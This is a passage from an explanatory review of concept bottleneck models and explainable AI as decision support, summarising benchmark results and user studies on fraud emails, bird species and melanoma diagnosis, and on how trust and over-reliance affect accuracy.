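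82% of participants preferred an explanation with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred one with 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend using at most 32. These preferences are the main evidence for that limit, because no participant did the prediction task with more than 32 concepts, and predictions were about as accurate with 32 as with 8. Even so, the 112 concepts in the usual bird models are probably too many for a person to check.

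### Separating bad labels from bad architectures

A model may fail to help because of its labels or its architecture. Skirzyński and colleagues can separate the two causes in their cartoon robots because they know the rule that determines each robot's type. They tested four architectures on the same sets of concepts: the standard bottleneck, the concept embedding model, ProbCBM (which represents each concept as a probability distribution) and ECBM (which learns concepts and answers together).

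The table shows accuracy before and after a simulated user corrected the concepts using the dataset's own labels, with no limit on the number of corrections. An ordinary network reached 88%.

| Concept labels | Standard | Concept embedding | ProbCBM | ECBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the true rule | 84.5% → 92.0% | 84.2% → 89.2% | 86.8% → 90.2% | 87.3% → 91.0% |
| Concepts an annotator would list | 77.6% → 85.7% | 85.8% → 87.6% | 86.1% → 86.1% | 74.0% → 84.3% |
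| The annotator's list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% → 53.6% | 84.8% → 84.8% | 82.1% → 73.8% | 83.8% → 72.9% |

All four architectures ended above 88% accuracy with the right concepts, but none did with the annotator's list, which omits the foot shapes missing from the training images. The incomplete list therefore explains the lower accuracy, though the architectures also failed in different ways. The concept embedding model still encoded the missing foot shape, but in a form its final layer could not use. ECBM became 8 points more accurate when Skirzyński and colleagues retrained it without the concept losses, so learning an incomplete list had made its encoding of the image worse.

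With CLIP's labels, corrections made the standard model much less accurate. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each of the model's own concept predictions to 0 or 1, without correcting any of them. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the model had been relying on leakage.

Their second benchmark measures how much work a model can take over. The model checks Sudoku boards against 27 rules, one for each row, column and block, and passes uncertain boards to a person. When its decisions had to be 99% accurate, an ordinary network could decide only 2.6% of the boards, while a standard bottleneck model could decide 79.8%. With blurrier images, the bottleneck model's share fell to 58.8%. Its accuracy on each concept fell by only a few points, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. The task suits bottleneck models unusually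 well, because a board is valid exactly when all 27 concepts are true.

### Emails and sparrows

No people took part in those simulations. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants in total. In one, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, using partly subjective concepts such as "operational tone". In the other, they told two species of sparrow apart by visible features such as a striped chest. The researchers used only photographs that showed all the relevant body parts, and checked the concept labels by hand.

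Each participant classified ten items, eight of which the model got right. One group had no help, and another saw the model's answer. A third group also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, and a fourth could switch those concepts on or off and see whether the model's answer changed. The last column below is approximate because three of its values are calculated from the previous two columns.

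| Help | Emails, all | Birds, all | Birds the model got right | Birds the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Answer | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Answer and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

In neither study were participants who saw the concepts significantly more accurate overall than those who saw only the answer. A gain in accuracy could also be misleading. Let *q* be the share of items the model gets right, *a<sub>r</sub>* the rate at which people accept its right answers, and *a<sub>w</sub>* the rate at which they accept its wrong ones. With two possible answers,

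$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a_r + (1-q)(1-a_w)$$

If *q* is 0.8 and people become 5 points more likely to accept any answer, accuracy rises by 3 points, even though they are no better at spotting errors. The bird results fit this pattern. Adding the concepts raised accuracy by 5 points where the model was right and lowered it by about 5 where it was wrong, although neither change was statistically significant. On the emails, however, the concepts helped people catch errors. Participants who saw the concepts correctly judged 68% of the emails the model got wrong, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer.

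Participants who could change the concepts generally chose the right ones to change. On the birds, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the others. But about a third of these participants never changed anything. Excluding them, the group's accuracy on the birds was 86%, significantly higher than the 79% when people saw only the model's answer.

Leaving out participants who did not use the feature undoes the random assignment, because people who use it may be more careful anyway. Bogani and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since the same exclusion did not produce a comparable improvement on the emails. The evidence for that is weak, because the odds ratio for a correct answer, compared with having no help, rose on both tasks after the exclusion, from 1.98 to 2.69 on the birds and from 1.65 to 2.04 on the emails. A study that required everyone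 to review the concepts would settle the question better.

### Studies with doctors

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that detects signs of melanoma and bases its diagnosis on them. The model learned from 3,611 images annotated by 14 dermatologists. On a scale from 0 to 1, the signs it chose overlapped with a clinician's by 0.27 on average, about the same as the overlap of 0.28 between two clinicians.

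In the main comparison, 116 clinicians then used the model. Their balanced accuracy was 66.2% unaided, 72.3% with the model's diagnosis and 73.2% when they also saw its explanation. The last increase could be due to chance. Yet the explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the model by 18%. Clinicians accepted 67.9% of the model's wrong diagnoses with explanations and 63.0% without. This difference could also be due to chance, but its confidence interval extends to an increase of almost 11 points, so the study can't rule out substantial harm.

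A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had a better result. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with the model's diagnosis, then the same images with its explanations as well. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a gain of less than half an image per person. It improved for 34 dermatologists and fell for 20. The paper suggests that this study succeeded where the earlier one had not partly because the model was more accurate and showed only its most confident explanation.

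The explanations always came second, so some of the gain may come from seeing the images twice. The network also now produced the diagnosis and the signs as separate outputs, so the signs on the screen were not necessarily the reason for the diagnosis. An explanation can help a doctor by pointing out something real in the image, even if the network did not use it.

Explanations may be less helpful when the model has a systematic fault. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The drop includes the effect of the biased predictions, so it does not show that the explanations reduced accuracy further.

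Experience seems to offer some protection. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that in skin diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues, lay people who saw explanations were more prone to follow the machine's advice uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. In the first melanoma study, clinicians who rarely used a dermatoscope lost the most accuracy when they saw explanations. The follow-up found no such link with years of experience.

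Free-text explanations carry a similar risk. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. The paper proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, because the explanations may keep the user from dismissing good advice.

### Trust that people feel and trust that the record supports

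*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to give a system the benefit of the doubt, from reliance on its output. It describes over-reliance as accepting wrong output or inappropriately leaving a decision to the system. A questionnaire can measure how much people trust a model, but whether that trust is warranted depends on how often the model has been right in similar cases and whether the user would have done better alone.

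In the first melanoma study, clinicians trusted the model much more when they agreed with its diagnosis (an average score of 7.55) than when they did not (4.80). The model's certainty made no difference to their trust, even when the screen displayed it, with scores of 6.95 for confident predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones. Trust that depends on agreement is a poor guide, because a doctor needs the model's advice most when her own diagnosis is wrong.

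People can also trust a model too little. In both of Bogani and colleagues' studies, participants rated whether the system was better than a novice, and those who changed concepts rated it lower than those who saw only its answer. Yet the system was right on 80% of the items, while unaided participants were right on 73% of the birds and 76% of the emails. Noticing wrong concepts may have made the participants who changed them doubt answers that were usually right.

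These participants never learned whether their answers were correct, so they had no track record to judge the model by. A hospital could tell its doctors how often the model has been right about similar patients. To see whether their reliance on the model has improved, it could then count how often they accept the model's correct answers and how often they accept its wrong ones.
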